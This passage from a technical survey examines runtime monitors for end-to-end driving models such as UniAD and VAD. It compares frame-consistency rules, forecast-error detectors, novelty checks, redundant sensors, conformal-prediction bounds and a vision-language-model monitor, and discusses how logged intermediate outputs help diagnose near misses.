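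A trained monitor has the same weakness. RiskMonitor's average precision was 65.6% on examples held out from the nuScenes training scenes, but 36.7% on the official validation scenes. UniAD had trained on the training scenes, so unfamiliar scenes affected both the planner and the monitor. Xiong and colleagues plotted the planning features and found a gap in the training examples. The new examples that fell into this gap were false alarms.

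**Miscalibrated confidence.** A monitor uses confidence scores to decide which detections to check and to weight the forecast paths. If the scores are miscalibrated, real pedestrians can fall below the cut-off and be missed, while phantoms can score high enough to pass it. Forecast probabilities can also be too low or too high. In the earlier crossing example, the other car had a 30% chance of driving into the ego vehicle's path. If the model gives that path a probability of only 10%, the calculated risk is 0.1, and a monitor with a threshold of 0.2 raises no alarm.

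People can also cause several of these errors deliberately by interfering with what the sensors receive. A monitor that relies on the driving model's perception is exposed to the same interference.

### Why a missed object is the worst case

UniAD's detector and planner both work from the same bird's-eye-view grid. If glare or an unusual shape leaves little trace of a bus in that grid, the detector outputs no box and the planner is unlikely to brake. Because of this common-cause failure, a monitor that relies on the detector's boxes raises no alarm when the planner is most likely to need correction.

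An object that the model never detects is harder for the monitor to catch than other errors, because it leaves no record that later evidence can contradict. A phantom car may vanish in the next frame, and a car with a wrong forecast soon leaves its predicted path. The usual ways of making a monitor more cautious, such as enlarging the boxes, checking all six forecast paths or lowering the alarm threshold, don't help with missed objects because they act only on road users already in the model's list of detections. Lowering the confidence cut-off can recover an object only if it scored just below the cut-off.

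The planner can also fail when detection succeeds. In the NeuroNCAP tests, UniAD's uncorrected plans usually hit the stationary vehicle even though UniAD had detected it. A monitor that used the detected boxes could have caught most of these planning errors. A monitor that shares the planner's perception is therefore useful mainly against errors made after perception.

Hidden features from an earlier stage might still contain a trace of a missed object. Xiong and colleagues trained one version of their monitor on the bird's-eye-view grid alone, which does not depend on the list of detections. On UniAD, its AUROC was 0.80, the same as RiskMonitor's, but its average precision was lower, at 32.6% compared with RiskMonitor's 36.7%. They do not report separate results for frames with missed objects, where the grid might have an advantage.

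Xiong and colleagues also show only individual examples of shared failure and do not count them. These failures would be simple to count in a simulator, which provides the true position of every road user. For each collision that the monitor missed, a researcher would check whether the model had output a box for the road user that the car hit. The result would affect whether engineers may treat the planner's and the monitor's failures as independent in a safety case.

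### What the remedies compare

To find an error in the model's outputs, a monitor needs something to compare them with. The table lists five options.

| Remedy | Compares the outputs with | Extra sensor or model | Can it reveal an object the model never detected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on changes between frames | Earlier outputs | None | No |
| Forecast check | What road users do next | None | No |
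| Novelty and uncertainty scores | Patterns in the training data | Usually small added networks | Only if the scene or plan also looks unusual |
| Diagnostic graph | Detections from other sensors | At least one more sensor and detector | Yes, if another sensor detects it |
| Second driving system | Another system's plan or warning | A second driving model | Yes, if the other system reacts to it |

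### Rules on changes between frames

Real objects do not jump or vanish, so implausible changes suggest a perception error. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, present a tool that checks such rules while a vehicle drives. Engineers write the rules in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold over time. One rule requires consistent detections. In simplified notation, with $F_t$ for the set of objects in frame $t$ and $P_t(i)$ for the confidence in object $i$, it reads

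$$\forall i\in F_t:\;\big(P_t(i)>0.8\;\wedge\;\text{inside}_t(i)\big)\Rightarrow\big(i\in F_{t-1}\;\wedge\;P_{t-1}(i)>0.7\big)$$

If an object has a confidence above 0.8 and is well inside the image, the rule requires that it also appeared in the previous frame with a confidence above 0.7. The rule excludes objects near the image edge to prevent alarms for those just entering or leaving the camera's view.

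Suppose a detector gives a cyclist a score of 0.9 in one frame, misses the cyclist in the second, and detects the cyclist again in the third with a score of 0.85. The rule checks only objects in the current frame, so it fires in the third frame but not in the second. A collision monitor would also need the reverse rule, which checks that every object detected with high confidence in the previous frame is still detected.

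A second rule requires each object's box to overlap its previous box by at least 30% of its area. This can reveal sudden jumps in position and cases where the tracker has confused two objects. But at a low frame rate, it can also flag correct detections. A cyclist crossing at 5 m/s moves 2.8 m in the 0.56 seconds between two UniAD frames, which is more than the length of a bicycle, so the two boxes would not overlap in a view from above.

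With ten objects in view, each rule took about 0.6 milliseconds or less per frame. Balakrishnan and colleagues tested the rules in CARLA on a cyclist in poor light and a partly hidden pedestrian, but measured only the computing time, so it is unclear how many errors the rules catch. Some alarms would be false, because a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van also appears suddenly. The rules would also miss the error if a model failed to detect a bus in every frame, because its outputs would be consistent.

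A second camera can help catch some missed objects. Rahman and colleagues describe a method that transfers each object detected in one view of a stereo pair to the other view and treats a missing match as a possible missed object. The method still fails if the detector misses the object in both images.

### Flagging only the forecast errors that matter

Forecast errors are often harmless. If the model forecasts that a car in the next lane will go straight, it does no harm if the car instead turns away from the ego vehicle, but an error of the same size can cause a crash if the car turns into the ego vehicle's lane. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, built a detector that reacts only to harmful errors.

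The detector uses the planner's cost, a number that rises as the situation gets worse, for example because another car is close. It samples possible futures for each road user from the forecast and calculates the cost of each. It then calculates the cost of what the road user actually did. If that cost is higher than nearly all the predicted ones, the forecast has failed in a way that matters for planning, and the detector raises an alarm that identifies the road user.

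With $M$ sampled futures, the detector raises an alarm when the observed cost reaches or exceeds at least $M-n$ of the predicted costs. Farid and colleagues count an event as a true anomaly if the observed cost falls in the worst share $p$ of the forecast's full cost distribution. The false-alarm rate then has the upper bound

$$\text{FPR}\le\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{M}{i}p^i(1-p)^{M-i}$$

With 100 samples and $p$ = 5%, requiring the observed cost to be at least as high as the costs of 99 samples limits the false-alarm rate to 3.7%. The bound on missed anomalies is one minus this bound, so it only guarantees a miss rate below 96.3%. Requiring 91 samples instead limits the miss rate to 2.8% but leaves the false-alarm rate almost unbounded. The actual rates can be much lower than these bounds.

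Farid and colleagues tested the detector on 260 simulated scenarios from nuPlan, a planning benchmark, after labelling 2,568 forecast periods by eye. The ego vehicle used a separate forecasting network, Trajectron++, and a conventional planner. About 3.5% of the periods contained a harmful forecast error.

| Detector | AUROC | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost compared with forecast costs | 0.946 | 8.4% | 7.9% |
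| Time-to-collision | 0.864 | 17.3% | 13.7% |
| Road user did something the forecast rated unlikely | 0.693 | 45.9% | 24.5% |

As the last row shows, a detector that reacts to any surprising movement, whether or not it matters to the plan, raises far too many alarms. Even the best detector would raise about 81 false alarms in 1,000 periods while catching 32 of the 35 harmful errors. Those rates use the threshold that performed best on the test data. When Farid and colleagues set the threshold from the formula alone, aiming for fewer than 5% misses, the detector missed 13.9% of the errors they had labelled. The formula limits how often the detector misses unusually high costs, which do not correspond exactly to the errors a human would consider harmful.

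The method needs no extra sensor, and calculating the alarm takes less than 0.1 milliseconds once the costs are available. UniAD and VAD do not output a planning cost, but a monitor could supply its own. Farid and colleagues combined time-to-collision and distance into a cost for recordings of human drivers.

The alarm comes only after a road user has started to depart from the forecast, which may leave little time to brake. The detector also takes the "observed" positions from the vehicle's own perception, so a bus that perception misses adds nothing to either the predicted or the observed cost.

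*Safety Evaluation of Motion Plans Using Trajectory Predictors* (2025) takes a related approach to wrong forecasts. Its monitor calculates the region that each road user could reach and checks whether the plan enters it. When recent forecasts have been poor, a filter enlarges these regions as a precaution. This could help when forecasts stay wrong for a while, as at an unfamiliar junction, but only for road users that the perception system has detected.

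### Looking for uncertainty and novelty

A model's uncertainty about its output might indicate errors. Monte Carlo dropout, a common way to measure uncertainty, runs the network several times with random parts switched off and checks how much the results differ. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) tested this method and ensembles, which compare the outputs of several separately trained networks, on driving networks in the Udacity simulator. The best configuration scored 94% on F3, a version of F1 that gives recall much more weight.

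The same idea failed on UniAD. Xiong and colleagues applied dropout to the planner's last layer and used the spread of the planned end points as the risk score. The AUROC was 0.50, or chance level, both on nuScenes and in NeuroNCAP.

The two results are hard to compare because the Udacity tests included harsh conditions and artificially damaged networks, which may be easier to recognise than a bad plan in ordinary traffic. Applying dropout only to the last layer also cannot reveal uncertainty that arises earlier in the network. If a bus on the road is missing from the features, every repetition produces a plan that doesn't account for it. Dropout throughout UniAD might work better, but Xiong and colleagues did not test that.

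*REDOUBT* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combines a check for unfamiliar scenes with a check on the plan. One network learns the distribution of the planner's hidden features in familiar traffic and measures how unlikely the current features are. Another estimates the risk that the plan leads to a collision or leaves the road, and combines this with the planner's confidence in its candidate paths. REDOUBT treats a situation as safe only if the scene is familiar and the decision is certain. It can therefore flag a confident plan in an unfamiliar scene, which an uncertainty check alone would pass.

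Wang and colleagues tested REDOUBT with four planners on nuPlan, treating the rarer half of the scenario types, about 5% of the data, as novel. With other traffic reacting to the ego vehicle, the average AUROC was 0.82 for recognising novel scenes and 0.76 for predicting collisions that were the ego vehicle's fault. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar scenes, REDOUBT also accepted 61% of novel ones. At a threshold that caught 95% of the collisions, it also flagged 58% of the cases without one.

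Wang and colleagues also report that the combined system found 90.5% of potentially unsafe cases, but they count every novel scene as unsafe, even when the car drove through it without a violation. Familiar scenes with a violation contributed only 1.2 of the 90.5 percentage points. Without a false-alarm rate for the combined system, readers can learn little from this figure about how useful the system's alarms would be.

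REDOUBT has not shown that it can catch a missed object, because the four planners receive the positions of other road users as input. Its novelty check could in principle run on the hidden features of a camera-based model, and an overturned lorry might make those features unusual. But a bus in bad light may produce familiar features, much like those of an empty street, which the check may not flag. In Advani and colleagues' audit, unusual features predicted VAD's bad plans little better than chance.

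### Comparing redundant sensors

Another sensor can detect what the cameras miss. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) compares the detections from a camera, a radar and a LiDAR (which measures distances with laser pulses) with each other and with the combined list that the vehicle makes from all three. For each pair of lists, three tests check whether the lists contain the same number of objects, whether matched objects are less than 2.5 m apart, and whether their classes agree. The system runs 18 such tests on Apollo in a simulator.

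A single failed test shows that something is wrong but not which sensor is at fault. A diagnostic graph links every test to the faults that could make it fail, and a program looks for the faults that best explain all the results. For example, if the radar and LiDAR agree but the camera disagrees with both, the camera is probably wrong.

In tests by Antonante and colleagues, the best method judged 93.3% of the possible faults correctly, but a high figure is easier to reach because most possible faults are absent at any given moment. The method found about 67% of the faults that were present, and 85% of the faults it reported were real. A monitor that only has to trigger the brakes may not need to locate the fault, and a simpler rule was better at deciding whether anything was wrong. Raising an alarm whenever any test failed was correct in 89% of cases, compared with 77% for the full method,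 which sometimes treated a failed test as a false alarm.

The comparison misses an error when both sensors make it. If the camera and the LiDAR both miss a pedestrian, their lists match and the test passes. Antonante and colleagues calculate that if every test failed whenever one of the outputs it compares was wrong, the graph could always identify up to five simultaneous faults. If a test can pass when everything it compares is wrong, the graph is only guaranteed to identify up to three. If a test can pass whenever any fault is present, there is no guarantee.

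In one simulated drive, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected the deer but the camera did not, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.43 m/s and needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. As the car approached, the deer left the radar's field of view and neither the camera nor the LiDAR detected it, so the alarm stopped until the radar detected the deer again. If a fallback had returned control soon after the alarm stopped, the car could have driven on towards the deer. Antonante and colleagues suggest a rule that treats an object as still present after it leaves a sensor's view. In ten repetitions at different times of day and in different weather, the first alarm came an average of 7.54 seconds before the collision, with no false alarms.

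*A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) requires the camera and the LiDAR to agree only on objects within a zone around the vehicle, which depends on its speed and steering angle. This avoids alarms about distant objects that do not matter yet. The evaluation used a model car in a laboratory.

UniAD and VAD use only cameras, so an independent check on either would need another sensor with its own detector. A second network on the same cameras is cheaper but less independent. Argus's separate perception model, BEVFormer, has the same design as the encoder that UniAD uses to build its bird's-eye-view grid, so the two may well miss the same objects.

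### Asking a second driving system

A monitor can use a second driving system to detect a problem without comparing any objects. In *Integrating End-to-End and Modular Driving Approaches for Online Corner Case Detection* (Kaljavesi, Su and Diermeyer, 2024), a modular system drives a research vehicle while an end-to-end model, TransFuser++, runs alongside it as a check. The end-to-end model outputs a path and one of four warning levels, from "OK" to "Brake". The monitor raises an alarm if the warning level rises but the modular system does not reduce its planned speed.

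On a test track, a partly hidden pedestrian stepped into the road. The modular system did not react correctly, and the safety driver had to intervene. The end-to-end model had already moved to a more serious warning level, and its disagreement with the modular system would have revealed the problem. Kaljavesi and colleagues could not trace the error to a single module, so a check on any one module's output might have missed it.

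Comparing the two planned paths was less useful. It revealed no real problems. When the modular system correctly moved out to pass a parked vehicle, the end-to-end model kept to the middle of the lane, and a monitor would probably have counted the disagreement as a fault. The study describes selected situations and gives no rates of false alarms or missed hazards.

The same arrangement could work in reverse, with a modular system checking UniAD. It requires a second complete driving model, although Kaljavesi and colleagues note that the checking system can run more slowly than the driving system. As a guide to how slowly, they suggest the reaction time of a human safety driver, about 1.2 seconds. At 10 m/s, the car travels 12 m in that time.

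Two different designs can still share errors. In this experiment, both systems used the same camera and LiDAR data, so a blinded sensor would have affected both. For the real-world part of its training, the end-to-end model also learned to detect objects from boxes that the modular system's detector had produced. If that detector regularly missed a certain kind of object, the training labels would have had the same gap.

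## Can the rate of missed hazards be bounded?

Conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting error margins, can put an upper limit on how often a monitor misses a hazard. The limit holds only on average, and only if the vehicle encounters the same mix of situations as the data used to set the margins. The method works with any forecasting model because it uses only a record of the model's past errors.

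### Enlarging each forecast

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, apply the method to forecasts of pedestrians' paths. They set aside recorded cases that the forecasting network did not train on, which is why this version is called split conformal prediction. For each of these $k$ calibration cases, they measure the distance between the forecast position and the true one, then sort the distances from smallest to largest. For an error limit $\delta$, the margin $C$ is the distance with rank

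$$p=\lceil (k+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. A monitor can enlarge every forecast box by $C$ in all directions before it tests for overlap with the plan.

With 199 calibration cases and a 5% limit, the rank is 200 × 0.95 = 190, so the margin is the 190th smallest error. A new case is equally likely to take any of the 200 possible ranks among the calibration errors, so the chance that its error is no larger than the 190th is at least 95%:

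$$P\big(\lVert Y-\hat Y\rVert\le C\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

Here $Y$ is the true position and $\hat Y$ the forecast. The argument assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. A case from an icy night is not exchangeable with 199 cases from summer days. Successive frames of one drive also violate this assumption, because they are nearly identical. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) handles this by using only the score of the hardest frame in each recorded trajectory.

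So far the margin covers one position at one moment, but UniAD's plan has six waypoints. To cover all six jointly, Lindemann and colleagues' method divides the 5% equally, which leaves 0.83% for each step. The rank becomes 200 × 0.9917 = 198.3, rounded up to 199, so the margin at each step is the largest error in the calibration data, which a single unusual case can determine. Covering all twelve steps of UniAD's motion forecasts would need rank 200, but there are only 199 cases, so the margin would be infinite. A finite margin for twelve steps needs at least 239 cases.

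*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2025) avoids the division by recording only the largest error over all time steps in each case. The 190th smallest of these values is a margin that covers all six steps at once. But the same margin applies half a second ahead and three seconds ahead, so it is wider than necessary for the near future.

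Lindemann and colleagues tested their margins in CARLA, at a junction with four pedestrians. They divided a 5% failure limit over 30 steps, so with 1,500 calibration cases, the margin at each step was the second-largest calibration error. The car came too close to a pedestrian in one of 100 test runs, which is within the 5% limit. The planner received every pedestrian's true current position, so the test included forecast errors but no detection errors.

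### How wider margins cause false alarms

Suppose two cars, each 1.85 m wide, drive side by side in lanes 3.5 m wide, with a gap of 1.65 m between them. If the 190th smallest error three seconds ahead is 1.5 m, the enlarged box stops just short of the ego vehicle. If the largest error is 4 m and the monitor has to cover all six steps, every car in the next lane triggers an alarm.

Real margins can be much wider than that. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calibrated constant-velocity forecasts on nuScenes, and the margins grew from about 1 m at half a second to about 27 m at six seconds. Better forecasts would shrink them, but even with a learned forecaster, Lindemann and colleagues found that the margins left no permissible path when they tried to plan the whole 30-second CARLA drive at once.

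UniAD and VAD forecast several paths for each road user, so the margin depends on which path the designer measures errors against. In the earlier crossing example, the other car probably yields 6 m short of the crossing point but might drive on. If errors are measured against the most likely path, driving on counts as an error of 6 m at two seconds. If more than about 5% of calibration cases have errors this large, the margin is at least 6 m. Measuring against the nearest forecast path gives a smaller margin, but the monitor then has to enlarge and check every forecast path.

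The 5% limit is also a share of all cases, not of hazards. Suppose 10 of 1,000 cases would end in a collision. The limit allows the margin to be too small in 50 of the 1,000, and all 10 collisions could be among those 50. The monitor would then miss every hazard and still meet its limit. This is plausible because collisions tend to happen when someone acts unexpectedly.

### Calibrating on hazards instead

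Calibrating the alarm only on unsafe cases bounds the rate of missed hazards. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) collect recorded cases in which another road user came too close, and look up how close the model had forecast it would come. They set the alarm threshold so that nearly all of these forecast distances fall below it. A new unsafe case then has a probability of at most $\epsilon$ of passing without an alarm.

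The method also needs little data. A 5% limit on the miss rate requires about 20 unsafe cases, and Luo and colleagues recommend about 30. With too few cases, the monitor has to raise frequent false alarms. They prove that if the threshold depends only on how scores rank, the false-alarm rate is at least $1-(1+T)\epsilon$, where $T$ is the number of unsafe cases and $\epsilon$ is the limit on the miss rate. With nine cases and a 5% limit, the monitor raises false alarms in at least half of all safe situations.

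A monitor using Trajectron++ forecasts on nuScenes, calibrated with 50 to 70 unsafe cases, kept the share of missed hazards within the limit and false alarms well below 1%. That is far better than the monitors described earlier, but the task was easier. The dataset supplied labelled road users, and "unsafe" meant that the human-driven car came within a set distance of one, weighted by direction and speed. A monitor for UniAD would have to work from UniAD's own detections and predict collisions.

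The limit on misses holds even if the score is uninformative. In a second experiment, on a robot arm that picks up objects, Luo and colleagues replaced the score with random numbers. The monitor still met the limit, but it raised false alarms in 90% to 95% of the safe cases. Judging a monitor therefore requires its false-alarm rate as well as its guaranteed miss rate.

Whether the miss rate can be bounded also depends on which cases are used to set the threshold. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrates a robot monitor only on successful runs, which limits false alarms but does not bound the miss rate. Cheng and colleagues set their thresholds for Apollo on safe driving, so those thresholds do not bound the miss rate either.

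### A monitor based on a vision-language model

In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) limit missed collisions without using the driving model's detections or forecasts. They draw the planned trajectory onto the front camera image, give the image to a vision-language model (a network that answers questions about pictures), and use a fixed prompt to ask whether the plan is safe. They tested Qwen3-VL and Cosmos-Reason2 without retraining either.

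The models' own answers were poor, so Marques and colleagues trained a simple classifier that uses the hidden features preceding the answer to estimate the probability that the plan is unsafe. They then calibrate on unsafe cases separately, as Luo and colleagues do, and do the same for safe cases. Calibration cases whose hidden features resemble those of the current scene count for more, so the threshold varies by scene. This weighting alone provides no guarantee, so they use a second set of calibration cases to correct the threshold. If the cases within each label are exchangeable, the chance of missing an unsafe plan is at most the chosen limit, here 10%.

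The test data came from CARLA scenarios with hard braking, pedestrians on the road and walls, none of which were in the calibration data. A plan counted as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds caused a collision. Of the 15,321 test frames, 2,489 were unsafe. The table gives the percentage of unsafe frames that were flagged and the percentage of safe frames that raised a false alarm.

| Version | Qwen: flagged | Qwen: false alarms | Cosmos: flagged | Cosmos: false alarms |
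|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer | 4.6 | 0.3 | 39.1 | 1.9 |
| One correction for both labels | 70.9 | 15.4 | 66.7 | 11.9 |
| Separate labels, same threshold in every scene | 77.5 | 27.7 | 80.5 | 30.4 |
| Full method | 89.6 | 51.8 | 88.4 | 44.5 |

The full method came close to the 90% target with both models, but it raised an alarm in about half of the safe frames. With Qwen, only about one alarm in four was correct, too few to justify hard braking.

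The version in the third row has the same theoretical limit of 10% misses, yet it missed 22.5% of unsafe frames with Qwen. The theory is sound, but its assumption failed because the test scenarios were new and the frames came from video of only 90 drives. Marques and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The full method's result near 90% is therefore a good test result, but it doesn't prove that the limit would hold elsewhere.

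### A monitor for rules that change

Most calibrated monitors are tied to one definition of danger and need recalibration when that definition changes. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that handles many definitions with a single calibration.

The network takes in images and estimates seven physical quantities, such as the clearance in front. For each quantity, it predicts the lowest and highest values over each of five recent time windows, which gives 70 numbers in all. A rule such as "the front and the left side have been clear for the last five steps" combines two of these numbers, and its score is the smaller of the two. Calibration sets a margin that is probably at least as large as the biggest overestimate among the 70 numbers. The monitor subtracts this margin from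 each number. If none of the reduced numbers is too high, no score that combines them with "and" or "or" can be too high either. The monitor certifies a rule if its reduced score is above zero, and otherwise reports that it is uncertain.

Because the guarantee covers only the past, the monitor can certify that the car has kept its distance over the last few steps, but not that it will do so on the planned trajectory. The monitor therefore cannot by itself limit missed collisions, though it could check whether the car is already breaking a rule.

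The guarantee can also be a weaker one that holds at one random moment of a drive, or a stronger one that holds at every moment. On recorded Waymo traffic, a rule about front clearance held almost all the time. The monitor certified it at 96.9% of moments under the weaker guarantee but only 64.1% under the stronger one, even though each drive lasted 8.8 seconds. The images were small bird's-eye drawings of the recorded traffic rather than camera pictures, so the test left out most of what makes perception hard.

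### What an average can hide

Another of Hoxha and colleagues' results shows that a monitor with a 90% guarantee can still miss many hazards. One safety-critical rule held at 96% of moments, and under the weaker guarantee, 98.5% of the monitor's certificates for this rule were correct. But because violations were rare, the 1.5% that were wrong covered 31.9% of the moments when a vehicle was breaking the rule.

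A monitor can meet its limit on average and still exceed it on some types of road. Suppose 90% of cases are on open roads, where the margin is large enough 98% of the time, and 10% are at junctions, where it is large enough only 68% of the time. The average is 95%, so the monitor meets a 5% limit on failures overall but fails in almost a third of the cases at junctions. Calibrating separately for junctions would fix this, but every additional category, such as night, rain or cyclists, needs its own calibration cases, and for a limit on missed hazards those cases have to be unsafe ones.

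The guarantee is also an average over the calibration sets an engineer might have drawn. Long and colleagues repeated a calibration for image classification 1,000 times, each time with 1,000 random examples and a 90% target. The average result was 90.1%, but only 54.7% of the calibration sets reached 90%. A manufacturer has only one calibration set and cannot tell whether it is one that reaches the target. Corrected versions of the method, which raise the rank slightly, reached the target with 90% to 100% of the sets. In this experiment, the corrections modestly increased the average number of candidate labels per image, from 1.8 to between 2.0 and 2.7.

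Luo and colleagues point out that their limit on the rate of missed hazards applies to each hazard separately. That may reassure a driver who meets one serious hazard in a lifetime, but a manufacturer may face clusters of misses. If one cause, such as unusual weather, affects a whole fleet, many vehicles could miss hazards on the same day.

### Objects without a forecast

Calibration on detected road users leaves out the ones that UniAD misses, which have no forecast to enlarge. The computed error rate is therefore lower than the real one.

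The calibration has to start with the detector to include missed objects. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) compares a camera detector's boxes with all labelled objects and chooses the confidence cut-off that keeps the average share of missed objects below 20%. With a separate cut-off for each kind of bad weather in one dataset, the detector missed about 19% of objects and output between 1.6 and 6.2 false boxes per image. With a single cut-off for all weather, it missed 25.1% of objects in fog.

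A cut-off calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Calibrating on night-time data brought the miss rate back within 20%, but produced 43 to 117 false boxes per image. A collision monitor that checked all of those boxes would raise alarms almost constantly. Even 20% is a generous limit for a car, and stricter limits may have no suitable cut-off because some objects get no box at any confidence.

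### When the monitor changes the traffic

Lindemann and colleagues assume that the car's actions do not affect how pedestrians move. This assumption fails when a monitor brakes the car, because a pedestrian waiting at the kerb may step out when the car slows down. The calibration data were recorded without the monitor, so they contain no such reaction.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, using a forecaster designed to ignore this reaction. They calibrated a margin of about 0.54 m, meant to contain 90% of paths, on pedestrians who did not react to the car. When the pedestrian did react, almost no paths stayed within the margin. Recalibrating after each change to the car's plan also failed at first, because each new margin changed how the car drove and therefore how the pedestrian moved.

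Their solution starts with a very wide margin and narrows it in rounds. After each round, they measure the errors again and add an allowance for how much the pedestrian might react to the next change of plan. The margin settled at about 0.78 m and met the target throughout. However, the allowance requires a known limit on how strongly people react to a car, which is easy to obtain in a simulator but hard on a street. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) also recalibrates in rounds, and reports success rates up to 9.6% higher than other conformal methods in simulations with two or three road users.

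Intervention also removes evidence needed for calibration. As with Argus's takeovers, successful braking prevents the collision that would show the alarm was needed. Luo and colleagues define an unsafe case by what would have happened without a warning. Researchers can determine this in simulation by running the same scene with the monitor off, but they cannot do so on the road.

### Margins that adapt while driving

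Adaptive conformal inference drops the assumption of exchangeability and adjusts the margin after every forecast. *When World Models Lie* (2026) gives the update rule, written here with $\delta$ for the long-run error limit and $\delta_t$ for the limit in use at step $t$:

$$\delta_{t+1}=\delta_t+\lambda(\delta-\text{err}_t)$$

The error $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the road user left the margin and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets how fast the limit adjusts. With $\delta$ = 5% and $\lambda$ = 0.01, one miss lowers the limit in use from 5% to 4.05%, which widens the next margin. Each success raises the limit by 0.05 percentage points, so it takes 19 successes to offset one miss.

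Whatever the traffic does, the share of misses over a long drive approaches 5%. After $T$ forecasts it differs from 5% by at most

$$\frac{(1-\delta)+\lambda}{\lambda T}=\frac{96}{T}$$

The bound is 9.6 percentage points after 1,000 forecasts and about one point after 10,000, which UniAD would take an hour and a half to produce. It does not restrict when the misses occur. The long-run share of misses can be correct even if the margin is too wide during an hour of empty motorway and too narrow at the first junction after it.

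The vehicle also has to observe each outcome before it can adjust. It must wait three seconds to check a three-second forecast, and it never records an error for a pedestrian it did not detect. The method can therefore tune the margins around forecasts, where errors are frequent and mostly harmless, but it cannot directly tune the rate of missed collisions because the feedback would have to come from crashes.

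## Do the intermediate outputs explain what the planner did?

Detections and forecasts can show an engineer where an error arose, but they do not prove what caused the plan. Some planners never receive the displayed detection boxes, and others depend mainly on the car's own speed.

### Diagnosing a near miss

Suppose a safety driver has to brake because the ego vehicle kept driving towards a cyclist who was crossing the road. The vehicle stored its detections, forecasts and plans, and an engineer compares them with the video. There are three main possibilities:

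- The model output no box for the cyclist. The repair then lies in perception, for example more training images of cyclists in that light, a lower confidence cut-off or another sensor.
- The model detected the cyclist but forecast that they would wait at the kerb. The forecasting stage needs more examples of cyclists who set off.
- The model detected the cyclist and forecast the crossing correctly, but still planned to drive through the same spot. The planner's training needs to change, for example by giving the collision loss more weight.

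Without the intermediate outputs, all three faults would look the same, because the log would contain only a path that leads into the cyclist. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, propose keeping such a history for crash investigations. They discuss the "Molly problem", in which an empty self-driving car hits a girl crossing the road alone, with no witnesses. They cite a survey of 296 people, 97% of whom expected the car's software to register that it had hit someone.

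A log can also show a cause that is hard to see in the video. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe a test in which researchers at the security company McAfee put a black sticker on a 35 mph speed limit sign. A Tesla read the sign as 85 mph and accelerated. The sticker was easy to overlook, but the car's display showed the wrong limit, which explains the acceleration.

The log has to include more than the final boxes. From those boxes alone, an engineer can't tell whether a missed cyclist scored just below UniAD's confidence cut-off or wasn't represented in the network at all, and the two cases need different fixes.

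The same kind of comparison, made across many drives, can show which part of a model to improve. In the NeuroNCAP tests, UniAD usually hit a stationary vehicle that it had detected, which suggests that the planner needs improvement. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) separates perception from planning for VAD in closed-loop driving. In one version, VAD's planner received the true positions of road users and lanes from the simulator instead of features from VAD's own perception. Other versions kept the camera input and changed how the planner worked. Driving scores are out of 100.

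| Version of VAD | Driving score |
|---|---|
| Original | 44.31 |
| True scene data instead of learned perception | 48.76 |
| Planner predicts positions instead of steps between them | 47.48 |
| The same, with more weight on planning in training | 51.42 |
| Positions, with low-confidence detections and map elements filtered out | 50.53 |
| All three planner changes | 56.38 |

True scene data raised the score by 4.5 points, while the three planner changes raised it by 12.1, so an engineer with limited time would do better to start with VAD's planner than its detector. These are averages over 220 routes, so they do not show what went wrong in any single crash.

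### What displays do for drivers and passengers

Most research on showing these outputs to people studies drivers and passengers, and much of it measures trust. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which showing the car's planned path raised trust, while showing the predicted paths of other road users raised mental load. In *Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (2019), adding predictions of future events to status updates did not change how much drivers said they trusted the car, although the researchers report that it improved drivers' understanding. Drivers' stated trust also did not match their behavior.

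*Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) compared explanations at three levels of situation awareness, usually defined as noticing what is there, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. Trust was highest at the middle level, but explanations at that level also took more mental effort, especially when purely visual. Motion forecasts of other road users are essential for a collision monitor, but these results suggest that they add little to a passenger's trust.

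A convincing display could also raise trust in a bad planner, so higher trust is not always desirable. *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the opposite problem. In the study, 39 people each took three simulated drives of about four minutes and heard spoken announcements about what the car had detected and why it was stopping or turning. One drive used vague terms such as "vehicle" and "road user", which hid any errors. The other two used specific terms, and the announcements contained errors in 1 of 22 cases in one drive and 12 of 24 in the other.

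The wrong announcements, such as calling a pedestrian a cyclist, never affected the driving. The car obeyed the rules and avoided collisions in all three drives. Yet on a seven-point scale, average perceived safety fell from 4.93 with one wrong announcement to 3.86 with twelve, and anxiety rose from 2.79 to 3.93. With vague announcements, both ratings were close to those for the drive with one error.

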